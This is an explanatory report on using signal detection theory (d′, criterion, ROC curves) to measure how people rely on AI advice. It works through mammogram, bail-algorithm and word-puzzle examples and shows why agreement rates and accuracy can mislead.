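# Signal detection theory as a framework for human reliance on automated and AI advice

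## What is signal detection theory, and how does accepting advice become a detection problem?

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. It treats the decision-maker, whether a person or a machine, as a detector with two separate properties: how well it can tell two states of the world apart, and how readily it answers "yes". Psychologists adopted the theory in the 1950s to study how people perceive faint lights and sounds. Researchers have since applied it to memory, medical diagnosis, baggage screening and the testing of machine classifiers. They also use it to analyse how people respond to alarms, automated decision aids and AI recommendations.

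People who get advice from a machine can err by following bad advice or by ignoring good advice. Someone who decides to trust the machine more will ignore good advice less often but follow bad advice more often, without getting any better at telling the two apart. Signal detection theory provides separate measures of a person's ability to tell good advice from bad and of their general willingness to take advice.

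The running example is a radiologist who reads mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and either recalls each patient for further tests or clears her. AI software may also have flagged a mammogram, but the theory is easier to follow without the software, so the example starts with the radiologist working alone.

### The working parts

Suppose the radiologist reads 200 scans, half of them from patients who turn out to have a tumour. These numbers are invented, and tumours are far rarer in real screening. The tumour is the "signal", and recalling the patient counts as a "yes" response.

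| | Recalls the patient | Clears the patient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 70 hits | 30 misses | 100 |
| No tumour | 16 false alarms | 84 correct rejections | 100 |

Only two of the four counts are independent, because a reader who finds 70 of 100 tumours must miss the other 30. The theory therefore uses two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of signal cases that get a "yes", here 0.70. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of non-signal cases that get a "yes", here 0.16. Doctors call H the "sensitivity" of a test and 1 − F its "specificity", but in signal detection theory "sensitivity" means a distance, written d′ ("d-prime").

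The radiologist makes mistakes because the evidence is noisy. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* assumes that an observer condenses everything relevant in a scene into a single number, the strength of the evidence. This number varies from case to case even when the true state is the same. Some of the variation comes from outside the observer, such as dense tissue or the angle of the image, and some from inside, such as noise in the nervous system. Over many scans, the evidence values form two bell curves, one for patients without a tumour and one, further to the right, for patients with a tumour. The standard version of the theory assumes that both curves are normal and have the same spread.

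The curves overlap because some healthy tissue looks worse than some tumours, so some errors are unavoidable for scans in that region. The radiologist chooses a cut-off, called the criterion, and recalls every patient whose evidence exceeds it. Lowering the criterion catches more tumours but also recalls more healthy women, and raising it does the opposite.

A rational observer's criterion, the amount of evidence required to report a signal, depends on how common signals are and on the consequences of each kind of error. In *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*, O'Brien and Feldman borrow the example of someone who is listening to the stereo and thinks the phone may have rung. Someone expecting an important call will answer on weaker evidence, and so will sometimes pick up a phone that has not rung, even though their hearing is no different.

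Two numbers now describe the radiologist. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in units of their common standard deviation. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the radiologist is guessing. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A negative c is liberal, meaning the radiologist says "yes" readily, and a positive c is conservative.

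Both numbers follow from the two rates. Put the zero of the evidence scale at the midpoint, so that the no-tumour curve peaks at −d′/2 and the tumour curve at +d′/2. The hit rate is then the share of the tumour curve to the right of c, and the false alarm rate is the share of the no-tumour curve to the right of c:

H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. Its inverse, z, turns a share back into a position on the curve, and any spreadsheet can compute it. Applying z to both equations gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second from the first leaves d′, and adding them leaves −2c:

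d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

For the radiologist, z(0.70) = 0.524 and z(0.16) = −0.994, so d′ = 0.524 + 0.994 = 1.52 and c = −½(0.524 − 0.994) = 0.24. The peaks are about 1.5 standard deviations apart, and the radiologist is slightly conservative, recalling patients only when the evidence is somewhat stronger than the midpoint.

A third symbol, β ("beta"), expresses the same cut-off as a ratio. At any level of evidence, the height of the signal curve divided by the height of the non-signal curve gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that evidence is if a tumour is present than if it is absent. β is the likelihood ratio at the cut-off. When the two curves have equal spreads, ln β = c × d′. The radiologist's β is therefore e^(0.24 × 1.52), or about 1.43, so the radiologist recalls a patient only if the evidence in the scan is at least 1.43 times as probable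 with a tumour as without one. A neutral observer has c = 0 and β = 1. Some texts measure the cut-off from a different zero point. Landy measures it from the peak of the non-signal curve, which would put the same radiologist's criterion at 0.99. A reader who mistook that figure for c would greatly overestimate the radiologist's caution.

If d′ stays at 1.52, the radiologist's hit and false-alarm rates depend on the criterion. At c = 0, the radiologist would find about 78% of tumours and recall 22% of healthy patients. The figures would be 90% and 40% at c = −0.5, and 40% and 4% at c = 1. Plotting every such pair, with F along the bottom and H up the side, gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows all the combinations possible at that sensitivity. For an observer who is guessing, the curve is the diagonal, where H equals F. Greater sensitivity bows the curve towards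 the top left corner, where every tumour is found and no healthy patient is recalled. A change of criterion moves a person along the curve, and only a change in sensitivity moves them to another one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes how one person could supply several points on the same curve by taking a memory test three times, with instructions to be liberal, neutral and then conservative.

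### From radar screens to control rooms

The idea that errors come from noisy evidence is older than signal detection theory. The Open Encyclopedia traces it to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that the felt heaviness of a weight varies randomly from one lift to the next, so the lighter of two weights sometimes feels heavier. Twentieth-century work added a rule for making decisions from such noisy evidence. Langholtz (2025) traces signal detection theory to the interpretation of electronic signals in early radar. Hanover College's teaching page *Signal Detection Theory* describes the wartime display as a round screen on which a line swept around from the centre to show where the antenna was pointing. The operator had to decide which of the brief traces on the screen came from a real object.

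Engineers and mathematicians published the formal theory in 1954, building on statistical decision theory. That same year, the psychologists Wilson Tanner and John Swets applied it to human vision. David Green and Swets later wrote the standard book on it, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966).

Signal detection theory also applies when the evidence is easy to perceive, or isn't sensory at all. O'Brien and Feldman give the example of a height of 5 feet 6 inches, which is easy to read but could belong to a man or a woman because the two distributions overlap. They report a 1971 experiment by Michael Kubovy, Amnon Rapoport and Amos Tversky in which people sorted heights in this way. The participants' d′ matched what the two distributions implied, and their answers fitted a fixed cut-off better than one that varied. An operator who reads a temperature gauge to judge whether the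 cooling system is failing faces the same kind of problem.

That generality allowed researchers to apply the theory to automation. An alarm is also a detector. It takes a noisy measurement, compares it with a threshold and gives a yes or a no, so it has its own hit rate, false alarm rate, d′ and criterion. In *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) list as one of the theory's advantages that a single metric covers the human, the machine and the two together.

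*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) put the human and the machine into one model. It considers automated factories, airliner flight decks and power plant control rooms, where an automatic monitor watches a process and alerts a human operator, who then examines the data, confirms or overrules the alert, and acts. The model treats the monitor and the operator as two detectors in series. They observe noisy channels that are partially correlated, so a disturbance that misleads the machine will to some extent mislead the person too, which makes the person a less independent check than they may seem.

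Designers usually set the machine's threshold where the automatic monitor, considered alone, makes the best trade between detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods's main result was that this setting does not give the best performance for the person and machine together. Performance depended heavily on how the threshold interacted with the operator's monitoring strategy, and they expected large gains from choosing the threshold with the operator's workload in mind. An operator who looks closely only after an alert will never examine an event that the machine missed, while each needless alert uses up attention that other tasks need. The analysis was theoretical, but later work on alarms and AI advice used the same basic model, in which the aid and the person each have a sensitivity and a criterion. For instance, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*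 (2019) gives the two separate values of d′ before working out how much the human contributes to the outcome.

### Two judgments in one decision

Once turned on, the radiologist's software flags 80 of the 100 scans with a tumour and 20 of the 100 without, so it is right about 160 scans and wrong about 40. Leaving a scan unflagged also counts as advice that the scan is clear. The radiologist sees the image and the software's output together, then recalls or clears the patient as before. Researchers can score this decision in two ways, and much confusion in the literature comes from mixing them up.

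In the *task judgment*, the signal is the tumour, and the radiologist decides whether the patient has one. "Yes" means recalling her, and the software's output is one input among others. A flag makes a tumour more probable, so the radiologist should be readier to say "yes" when there is a flag and less ready when there isn't. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) derives this rule for any aid that sorts cases into two classes. Models that give the person a separate criterion for each possible output of the aid are called contingent criterion models.

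In the *advice judgment*, the signal is that the software's advice about the scan is correct. "Yes" means accepting that advice, whether it is a recall or an all-clear. A hit is now accepting correct advice, and a false alarm is accepting wrong advice. The evidence axis now represents how sound the advice looks instead of how much the scan looks like cancer. That judgment draws on the radiologist's own reading and anything else that bears on the software's reliability in this case. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) use this scoring in *Beyond AI advice*, where d′ is a person's ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice, and a negative c means the person tends to accept AI advice.

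Here are the same 200 decisions under both codings, again with invented counts.

| Patient | Software | Radiologist | Scans | Task judgment | Advice judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | Flag | Recalls | 75 | Hit | Hit |
| Tumour | Flag | Clears | 5 | Miss | Miss |
| Tumour | No flag | Recalls | 10 | Hit | Correct rejection |
| Tumour | No flag | Clears | 10 | Miss | False alarm |
| No tumour | Flag | Recalls | 10 | False alarm | False alarm |
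| No tumour | Flag | Clears | 10 | Correct rejection | Correct rejection |
| No tumour | No flag | Recalls | 5 | False alarm | Miss |
| No tumour | No flag | Clears | 75 | Correct rejection | Hit |

In the fourth row, the software did not flag a tumour and the radiologist cleared the patient. As a judgment about the patient, this is a miss, because the radiologist said "no" when a tumour was present. As a judgment about the advice, it is a false alarm, because the radiologist said "yes" to an all-clear that was wrong. The coding doesn't affect whether a decision is right or wrong, but it can change the decision's label, and therefore the rates that go into the formulas.

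If we score the decisions as task judgments, H = 85/100 and F = 15/100, so d′ = 2.07 and c = 0. The radiologist and the software together separate the two groups of patients better than the radiologist did alone, and they have no overall bias towards recall. If we score the same decisions as advice judgments, H = 150/160 and F = 20/40, so d′ = 1.53 and c = −0.77, which means the radiologist is distinctly liberal about accepting advice.

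Splitting the scans by the software's output shows why the two scores are consistent. The radiologist's task criterion is −0.77 among flagged scans and +0.77 among unflagged scans, with a d′ of 1.53 in each group. The software has lowered the criterion on flagged scans and raised it by the same amount on unflagged ones. These shifts cancel in the overall task score but add up in the advice score, because both move the radiologist towards agreeing with the software.

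Experiments on computer prompts for cancer search usually report the task judgment. In *The message matters*, people searching for cancers raised more false alarms when a prompt indicated a cancer than when it did not, as expected if the criterion moves with the prompt. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) used the task coding for a word puzzle. Its 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some with recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time and some without. Recommendations lowered c by about 0.2 to 0.3 compared with no assistance and had no significant effect on d′. The lower c means that people became more willing to report a theme, not that they became more willing to agree with the AI, which could also recommend "absent". Each person judged only 20 sets, so the individual estimates are rough, but the shift in the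 group averages was clear. Benk and Miller distinguish evaluating the options from assessing the soundness of the advice, and argue that once a system makes a recommendation, assessing the advice affects how people evaluate the options.

### One experiment scored both ways

The data from Peters and Scharlau (2025), *Interacting with fallible AI*, can be coded both ways. Their 131 participants sorted images into two categories (abstract forms of type A or B, or real and fake pictures), first alone and then, in a later session, with advice they believed came from an AI. The advice was correct about 90% of the time at the start and the end, and much less often in between. When responses are coded as task judgments, average d′ rose from 0.95 without advice to 1.83 with it.

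They also calculated task sensitivity separately for trials with correct and incorrect advice, and found 2.46 and 0.28 respectively. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports the same ordering for cancer search, with d′ highest when the prompt was correct, lower without a prompt and lowest when the prompt was wrong. Such differences in task d′ can come entirely from a criterion that follows the advice, even if bad advice does not damage people's ability to see. The invented radiologist's own sensitivity was 1.53 throughout, yet the table gives a task d′ of 3.07 for correct advice and exactly 0 for wrong advice. Correct advice pushes the radiologist towards "recall" on every tumour and towards "clear" on every healthy scan, which moves the hit and false-alarm rates apart. Wrong advice pushes in the opposite direction and brings them together.

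For the advice judgment, a response counts as acceptance if the participant gave the answer that the AI had recommended. Participants accepted correct advice on 19,288 of 22,554 trials (86%) and wrong advice on 2,595 of 5,742 trials (45%). Pooled over all participants, these rates give d′ = 1.18 and c = −0.47, which means that participants had some ability to tell good advice from bad and leaned towards accepting advice.

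How strongly participants leaned toward accepting advice depends on what counts as accepting it. A person who would have given the same answer anyway has not clearly accepted the advice. Berger and colleagues therefore count only cases in which the person's own judgment disagreed with the AI, and measure how often the person switched to the AI's answer. Peters and Scharlau also recorded such switches. When the advice contradicted a participant's answer from the first session, the participant adopted it in 74% of cases if it was correct and in 35% if it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of 1.05, close to the earlier figure, but a c of only −0.13. Most of the apparent bias toward accepting came from trials on which the participant already agreed with the advice.

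### When the error is the signal

A good part of the literature on overseeing AI reverses the advice judgment by treating the machine's error as the signal. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs. This suits an overseer, whose job is to catch errors. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) take the same approach in *Beyond Accuracy*, where language models audit another AI's recommendations. In that study "yes" means reject, so a hit is the rejection of a flawed recommendation and a false alarm is the rejection of a sound one.

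The switch does not change sensitivity, but it reverses the sign of the criterion. The hit rate for errors is 1 − F, the share of wrong advice that the person rejects, and the false alarm rate is 1 − H, the share of correct advice that the person rejects. Since z(1 − p) = −z(p), the new d′ is z(H) − z(F), the same as before, and the new c is ½[z(H) + z(F)], the negative of the old value. The radiologist who had a c of −0.77 for accepting advice has a c of +0.77 for rejecting it.

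The sign of c can also be wrong because of a simple error. The Open Encyclopedia explains correctly that a liberal observer has a negative c, but its computing formula leaves out the minus sign. Its table of examples therefore gives a value of −1.06 to a person who says "yes" to only 48% of signals and 2% of non-signals, which is conservative, so c should be positive. A reported criterion is hard to interpret without knowing what the signal was, what "yes" meant and which sign the formula uses. Chen and colleagues report a fall in c, which meant that their overseers had begun to reject more of the AI's work, but the same fall in the study by Berger and colleagues would mean that people had begun to accept more of it.

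## What do agreement rates and accuracy hide?

The usual measures of how people use AI advice are simpler than d′ and c. They include the acceptance rate, which is the share of all advice that a person follows and which many papers call the agreement rate, and the accuracy of the final decisions. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately. Sixteen reported final accuracy, eight the agreement rate, and eight the "switch fraction", or how often people changed their first answer after seeing the advice. The review excluded experiments that used only these measures, so they are probably more common in the wider literature.

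Acceptance rate and accuracy both depend on how often the person accepts correct advice (the hit rate) and incorrect advice (the false alarm rate). They also depend on how often the AI is right, which the person does not affect.

### What goes into an agreement rate

Let p be the share of the advice that is correct. A person accepts a share H of the correct advice and a share F of the wrong advice, so

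acceptance rate = pH + (1 − p)F

When there are only two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice leaves the right answer. The final decision is then right whenever the person accepts correct advice or rejects wrong advice:

accuracy = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F)

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and two people, Ana and Ben, use it for the same two-choice task. Ana accepts 90% of the correct advice and 40% of the wrong advice. Ben accepts 80% of both.

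| | H | F | Acceptance rate | d′ | c | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 40% | 80% | 1.53 | −0.51 | 84% |
| Ben | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | −0.84 | 68% |

Ana and Ben both agree with the AI 80% of the time. Although the AI is also 80% reliable, this match doesn't show that either of them relies on it well, because the agreement rate doesn't reveal which advice they reject. Out of every 100 pieces of advice, Ana's 20 rejections include 12 of the AI's 20 errors, while Ben's include 4 errors and 16 correct answers. Ana is more accurate than the AI would be alone, but Ben is much less accurate and would gain 12 percentage points by accepting everything.

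Now suppose the developer improves the AI so that it is right 95% of the time, and Ana still accepts 90% of correct advice and 40% of wrong advice. Her acceptance rate becomes 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 87.5%, and her accuracy rises to 88.5%, which is now below the AI's own. A manager tracking agreement might suspect that she had grown complacent, though her d′ and c have not changed. Agreement rates are therefore a poor basis for comparing two AI systems, or easy cases with hard ones, unless the advice was equally accurate in both.

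Reporting only one of the two underlying rates doesn't solve the problem. Thirteen of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed reported over-reliance (accepting wrong advice), but only eight reported under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). If over-reliance falls, people may have become better at spotting errors or just warier of everything the AI recommends.

An agreement rate also counts decisions that the advice did not influence. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first court hearing, a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit cash bail or can go free on a signature. An algorithm scored each person's risk of missing court or committing a new crime, and recommended one option or the other. The researchers chose at random which cases came with the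 recommendation. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70% of the 943 cases where the judge did not see it, and in about 75.5% of the 948 cases where the judge did. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred without the algorithm, and showing the recommendation raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0.

The misclassification rate stayed the same despite those extra agreements. When the algorithm recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 52% after seeing it. When the algorithm recommended a signature, cash bail fell from 15% to 11%. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall share of cash bail was about 25% whether or not the judge saw the recommendation.

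The trial also suggests why agreement is such a popular measure outside the laboratory. If the judge imposes cash bail, nobody finds out what the person would have done if released on a signature, so the right and wrong decisions can't all be counted. Ben-Michael and colleagues could still estimate the difference in error rates between cases with and without a recommendation, but only because the trial randomly assigned which cases came with one. Anyone can count agreement from the court's records without a randomized trial.

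### How much accuracy can vary at one acceptance rate

Ana and Ben are far from the extremes. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out the full range of accuracy that is possible at any given acceptance rate, which they call adherence. Their result follows from the two formulas above. Writing A for the acceptance rate and subtracting one formula from the other gives

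accuracy = A + (1 − p)(1 − 2F)

With A and p fixed, everything depends on how much of the accepted advice is wrong.

In their example, an AI makes ten recommendations, seven of them correct, and a person accepts seven. If the person accepts the seven correct ones, all ten decisions are right. For each wrong recommendation the person accepts, they also reject a correct one, so accuracy drops by 20 percentage points, reaching 40% if they accept all three wrong ones. A 70% acceptance rate is therefore compatible with accuracy anywhere from 40% to 100%. For Ana and Ben's AI, an 80% acceptance rate is compatible with accuracy anywhere from 60% to 100%.

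The range narrows as the AI improves. If the AI is always right, there is no range, because every rejection is a mistake and accuracy equals the acceptance rate.

A low enough acceptance rate shows that a person is not doing better than the AI alone. In a two-choice task, a person beats the AI only if more than half of their rejections are of wrong advice. An AI that is right 70% of the time gives 30 wrong recommendations in every 100, so a person who rejects 60 or more cannot beat it, even if they reject all 30 wrong ones. At 90% accuracy, the same is true of a person who rejects 20 or more. Someone who accepts nearly everything may do slightly better or slightly worse than the AI, and the acceptance rate does not show which.

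Schoeffer and colleagues also calculated what happens to people who can't tell good advice from bad at all. For them H and F both equal A, and expected accuracy is

accuracy = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)A

If people accept AI advice at random on a two-choice task, their accuracy rises steadily with the share they accept, as long as the AI is right more than half the time. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, they will be right 50% of the time if they accept half of its advice, 58% if they accept 70%, and 70% if they accept all of it. An interface can therefore raise accuracy just by getting people to accept more advice, even if they still can't tell right advice from wrong (d′ = 0).

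They illustrate the danger with two imaginary interventions. People start by accepting half of the advice at random from an AI that is right 70% of the time, so their accuracy is 50%. One intervention makes them accept only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. The other makes them accept 90%, including every wrong recommendation. Accuracy is 60% in both cases, so the two would look equally effective in a study that reported only accuracy. In this report's terms, H and F are 43% and 0% after the first intervention, and 86% and 100% after the second.

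Fortunately, in a two-choice task the three totals together give back both rates:

H = [A + accuracy − (1 − p)] / 2p

F = ½[1 + (A − accuracy)/(1 − p)]

This can be applied to older experiments that published only averages, and Schoeffer and colleagues provide a software tool that solves equivalent equations. They re-analysed an experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) that compared static with interactive explanations of an AI's advice. The AI was right about 67% of the time. People with static explanations accepted 85.9% of the advice and were right 61.5% of the time, which means they accepted about 85% of the correct advice and 87% of the wrong advice. People with interactive explanations accepted about 86% of the correct advice and 92% of the wrong advice. The values of d′ are roughly −0.1 and −0.3, so neither group showed any ability to tell correct advice from wrong. In a 2024 experiment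 by Schoeffer and other co-authors, people without explanations accepted 67% of correct advice and 50% of wrong advice, for a d′ of about 0.43. Calculating d′ this way treats each group as one person, which can distort it, but the difference between the two experiments is much clearer in d′ than in the overall acceptance rates.

Schoeffer and colleagues summarize the quality of reliance with a single number, Q. Q is 0 when accuracy is the lowest possible at the person's acceptance rate and 1 when accuracy is the highest possible at that rate. They describe Q as unaffected by the AI's accuracy and so suitable for comparing studies. One drawback of Q compared with d′ is that guessing has no fixed score.

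A low Q in a study with a very accurate AI may mean only that people accepted most of the advice. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, a person who accepts advice at random gets a Q of 0.7 if they accept 20% of it and 0.3 if they accept 80%. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, a person who accepts 95% of the advice at random gets a Q of 0.1.

In small experiments, people can also outscore the AI by luck. If an AI is right on seven of ten cases and a person accepts seven of its recommendations at random, Schoeffer and colleagues calculate an 18% chance that the person will outscore the AI. The chance is 30% for a person who accepts nine. A few people outscoring the AI over ten decisions is therefore weak evidence that their judgment improved on its advice.

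### When accuracy rises because people accept more

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of accuracy rising in this way. In the study, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 listings with advice from GPT-5.1, and the researchers picked the listings so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photos and the specifications, a written explanation, or both.

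Accuracy rose from 61.8% with the bare verdict to 66.9% with the fullest display. People accepted correct advice more often (77.4%, up from 67.8%), but they also accepted wrong advice more often (64.6%, up from 56.2%). Those rates give a d′ of 0.31 with the bare verdict and 0.38 with the fullest display, while the criterion, c, fell from −0.31 to −0.56. If d′ had stayed at 0.31 and only the criterion had moved, accuracy would have reached 65.8%. The change in criterion can therefore account for about four of the five points gained, and Mishra and colleagues found no evidence that people had become better at telling correct advice from wrong.

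The accuracy gain was real, but it came from following an AI that was more accurate than the participants. Even with the full display, they scored below the 75% they would have reached by accepting every verdict. If the AI consistently mispriced a group of cars, the display would lead people to make more errors on those cars than before.

### When accuracy stays the same and the errors change

Accuracy can also stay the same while a person's decisions change a great deal. The radiologist from the running example has a d′ of 1.52 when working alone. If half of the patients have tumours, then with a criterion of c = −0.5 the radiologist finds 90% of the tumours and recalls 40% of healthy patients. With a criterion of c = +0.5, the radiologist finds 60% and recalls 10%. Accuracy is 75% in both cases, but the radiologist misses four times as many tumours with the second criterion.

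Benk and Miller looked for a change of this kind in a word-puzzle experiment, where c refers to the task judgment of whether a theme was present. The puzzles contained red herrings, words chosen to suggest a theme that wasn't there. The experiment had 290 participants in five groups. One group had no assistance. Three received a recommendation from a simulated AI, which was a fixed set of GPT-4 outputs that were right 70% of the time. The fifth got no recommendation but could explore the evidence for and against a theme, a design Benk and Miller call hypothesis-driven.

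| What participants saw | Change in c compared with no assistance |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and uncertainty cues | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools to explore other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Tools to explore the evidence, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

The groups did not differ reliably in d′ or in accuracy. Benk and Miller measured accuracy with Brier scores, which penalize forecasts for their distance from the outcome.

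Each person did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. Sensitivity improved between the two halves in every group, most in the group that explored the evidence without a recommendation. That group took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for the group that saw only a recommendation. Benk and Miller found that the criterion fell between the halves for people who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation. They found no such fall in the unassisted group or the group that explored the evidence without a recommendation.

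The most important comparison for design is between the group without recommendations, which shifted by −0.09, and the group with only a recommendation, which shifted by −0.19. Each shift has a standard error of 0.06. Only the second is statistically significant, but the 0.10 gap between them could easily be chance. The contrast with the explanation group, which shifted by −0.34, is much more convincing. The study found no difference in d′, but with 20 puzzles per person it could have missed one.

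Benk and Miller also found that people with more task knowledge had a higher d′ but no different criterion, and they conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. This conclusion goes beyond their evidence, because the participants were lay people who varied in how much they knew about such puzzles, and the finding concerns only where their criterion sat. Showing that knowledge gives no protection would require comparing how far a recommendation moved the criterion of people who knew more and people who knew less.

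Recommendations made people readier to report a theme, even though the AI could also recommend "absent". In Dane County, by contrast, the pull towards cash bail and the pull towards release cancelled out. One possible explanation is that unassisted participants were already very conservative, with a c of about 1.16, so they rarely reported a theme. Advice to say "absent" could hardly make them say it more often, while advice to say "present" could change many more of their answers.

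A calculation with invented numbers shows the size of this effect. Suppose a person with a d′ of 1 and a c of 1.16 sees equal numbers of puzzles with and without a theme. They respond even-handedly to the AI's advice, lowering their criterion by 0.8 whenever it says "present" and raising it by 0.8 whenever it says "absent". Their overall c falls by 0.28 to 0.88, which is about the drop Benk and Miller observed. But the same calculation raises overall d′ from 1 to 1.30, and Benk and Miller found no such improvement, so this effect probably explains only part of the drop. The AI may also have recommended "present" more often, or people may have found that advice more persuasive.

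### Is a shifted criterion a fault?

Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" and argue that designers should help people keep a stable standard of evidence. In signal detection theory, though, "bias" refers only to the position of the criterion, so a biased observer may be doing the right thing.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that an experiment can show people's decisions are flawed only if participants have enough information to work out the best decision in principle. That information includes how the experimenters will score each outcome, and either how common each state of the world is or a signal that gives its probability directly. Of 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's judgment, and only 10 of those met this standard in at least one condition.

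In one of their examples, a person decides whether to book a flight that may be delayed. Booking earns 50 cents if the flight is on time and loses a dollar if it is late. Not booking loses 50 cents if the flight would have been on time and earns 80 cents if it would have been late. Under these payoffs, the best policy is to refuse any flight with more than about a 36% chance of delay. A person who follows this policy will turn down many flights that leave on time, and an experimenter who counted only right and wrong answers would conclude that the person fears delays too much. That conclusion would be correct if every mistake cost the same, as in a simpler version of the example, because the best cut-off would then be 50%.

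Benk and Miller report no payoffs for the two kinds of error, so their results can't show whether the unassisted criterion was better or worse than the shifted one. As a rough estimate, with an assumed d′ of 1, moving c from 1.16 to 0.82 (the shift in the explanation group) would find about 12 more themes in every 100 puzzles that had one and produce between 4 and 5 more false reports in every 100 that did not. If the two kinds of puzzle are equally common, the shift is an improvement as long as a false report is less than about 2.7 times as bad as a missed theme. If the errors are equally bad, the recommendations moved people in the right direction. The shift would also have raised accuracy by about four points, less than one extra correct answer per person over 20 puzzles, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

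Benk and Miller motivate their study with the case of a forensic analyst who decides whether digital evidence identifies a suspect. A false match could put an innocent person under suspicion, and many people would consider that far worse than 2.7 missed matches. The same shift would then be harmful, and a report that accuracy had not changed would hide the harm.

A person who kept the same criterion whatever the AI recommended would be ignoring useful evidence, so a stable criterion isn't obviously the right goal either. The stronger form of Benk and Miller's worry is that the balance between the two kinds of error shifted without anyone deciding it should. People at many institutions have decided, at least roughly, how many false accusations or needless recalls to tolerate. An interface can move the error rates away from those levels while every accuracy report looks normal.

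The bail trial has the same problem on the algorithm's side. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the algorithm alone would have produced a larger share of false positives, meaning cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble if released on a signature. A judge who moved towards the algorithm's standard would impose more needless bail orders and perhaps prevent some crimes. Whether that is worse depends on how many needless bail orders a court would accept to prevent one crime.

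## How are sensitivity and the criterion measured, and when do the numbers mislead?

The hit and false alarm rates for the radiologist, for Ana and for Ben are exact because the examples are invented. Experimenters have to estimate both rates, perhaps from only a few dozen decisions per person, and a poor estimate still produces a d′ that looks precise. Someone who paid no attention to the AI can also get a fairly high d′.

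### From counts to d′ and c

Suppose a participant, Carla, receives 40 pieces of advice, 30 correct and 10 wrong. She accepts 24 of the correct ones and 3 of the wrong ones, so H = 0.80 and F = 0.30. The formulas give d′ = 0.842 + 0.524 ≈ 1.37 and c ≈ −0.16.

If Carla had rejected all ten wrong recommendations, F would be 0 and d′ would be infinite, because z(0) is minus infinity. Ten correct rejections are too few to show perfect discrimination, so researchers adjust the counts. The log-linear rule adds 0.5 to each of the four counts, and therefore 1 to each total. F becomes 0.5/11 = 0.045, H becomes 24.5/31 = 0.79, and d′ is 2.50. The 1/(2N) rule replaces only the extreme rate, so F becomes 1/(2 × 10) = 0.05 and d′ is 2.49.

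The two rules nearly agree here, but the 0.5 is arbitrary. In *The sampling distribution of d'*, Miller (1996) also tried replacing a count of zero with 0.0001, which would give Carla a d′ of 5.1.

Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, compared the two common rules by simulating 10,000 experiments for each combination of true d′, criterion and number of trials. The log-linear rule was usually more accurate and always underestimated d′, while the 1/(2N) rule could err in either direction. The errors grew as the simulated observers became very liberal. For an observer with a true d′ of 1 who said "yes" to 95% of non-signals, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average estimate of 0.56 over 100 trials. The correction can therefore make people who accept almost everything an AI recommends look worse at telling good advice from bad than they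 are.

Brown and White directly calculated the effects of many corrections and recommend adding between 0.25 and 0.5 to every count. Advocates of the log-linear rule likewise apply it to all participants, so that every score is calculated the same way. However, *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), in which people judged whether their teammates were humans or AIs, applied the log-linear formula only when a rate was 0 or 1. The study also excluded "not sure" answers, so its d′ covers only definite answers.

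### Ten wrong recommendations are very few

Carla's false alarm rate of 30% comes from only ten decisions, so its exact 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 65%. If we keep H at 0.80, an F of 7% would give her a d′ of 2.34 and a slightly conservative c of +0.33, while an F of 65% would give her a d′ of 0.45 and a liberal c of −0.62. Ten decisions are too few to tell whether she is good or bad at spotting errors, or even whether she leans towards accepting or rejecting. Even if she had rejected all ten, the interval would have reached 31%.

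A standard approximation, which Miller takes from earlier work, shows where the uncertainty comes from. The variance of z(p), for a rate p estimated from N trials, is about

p(1 − p) / (N × φ²)

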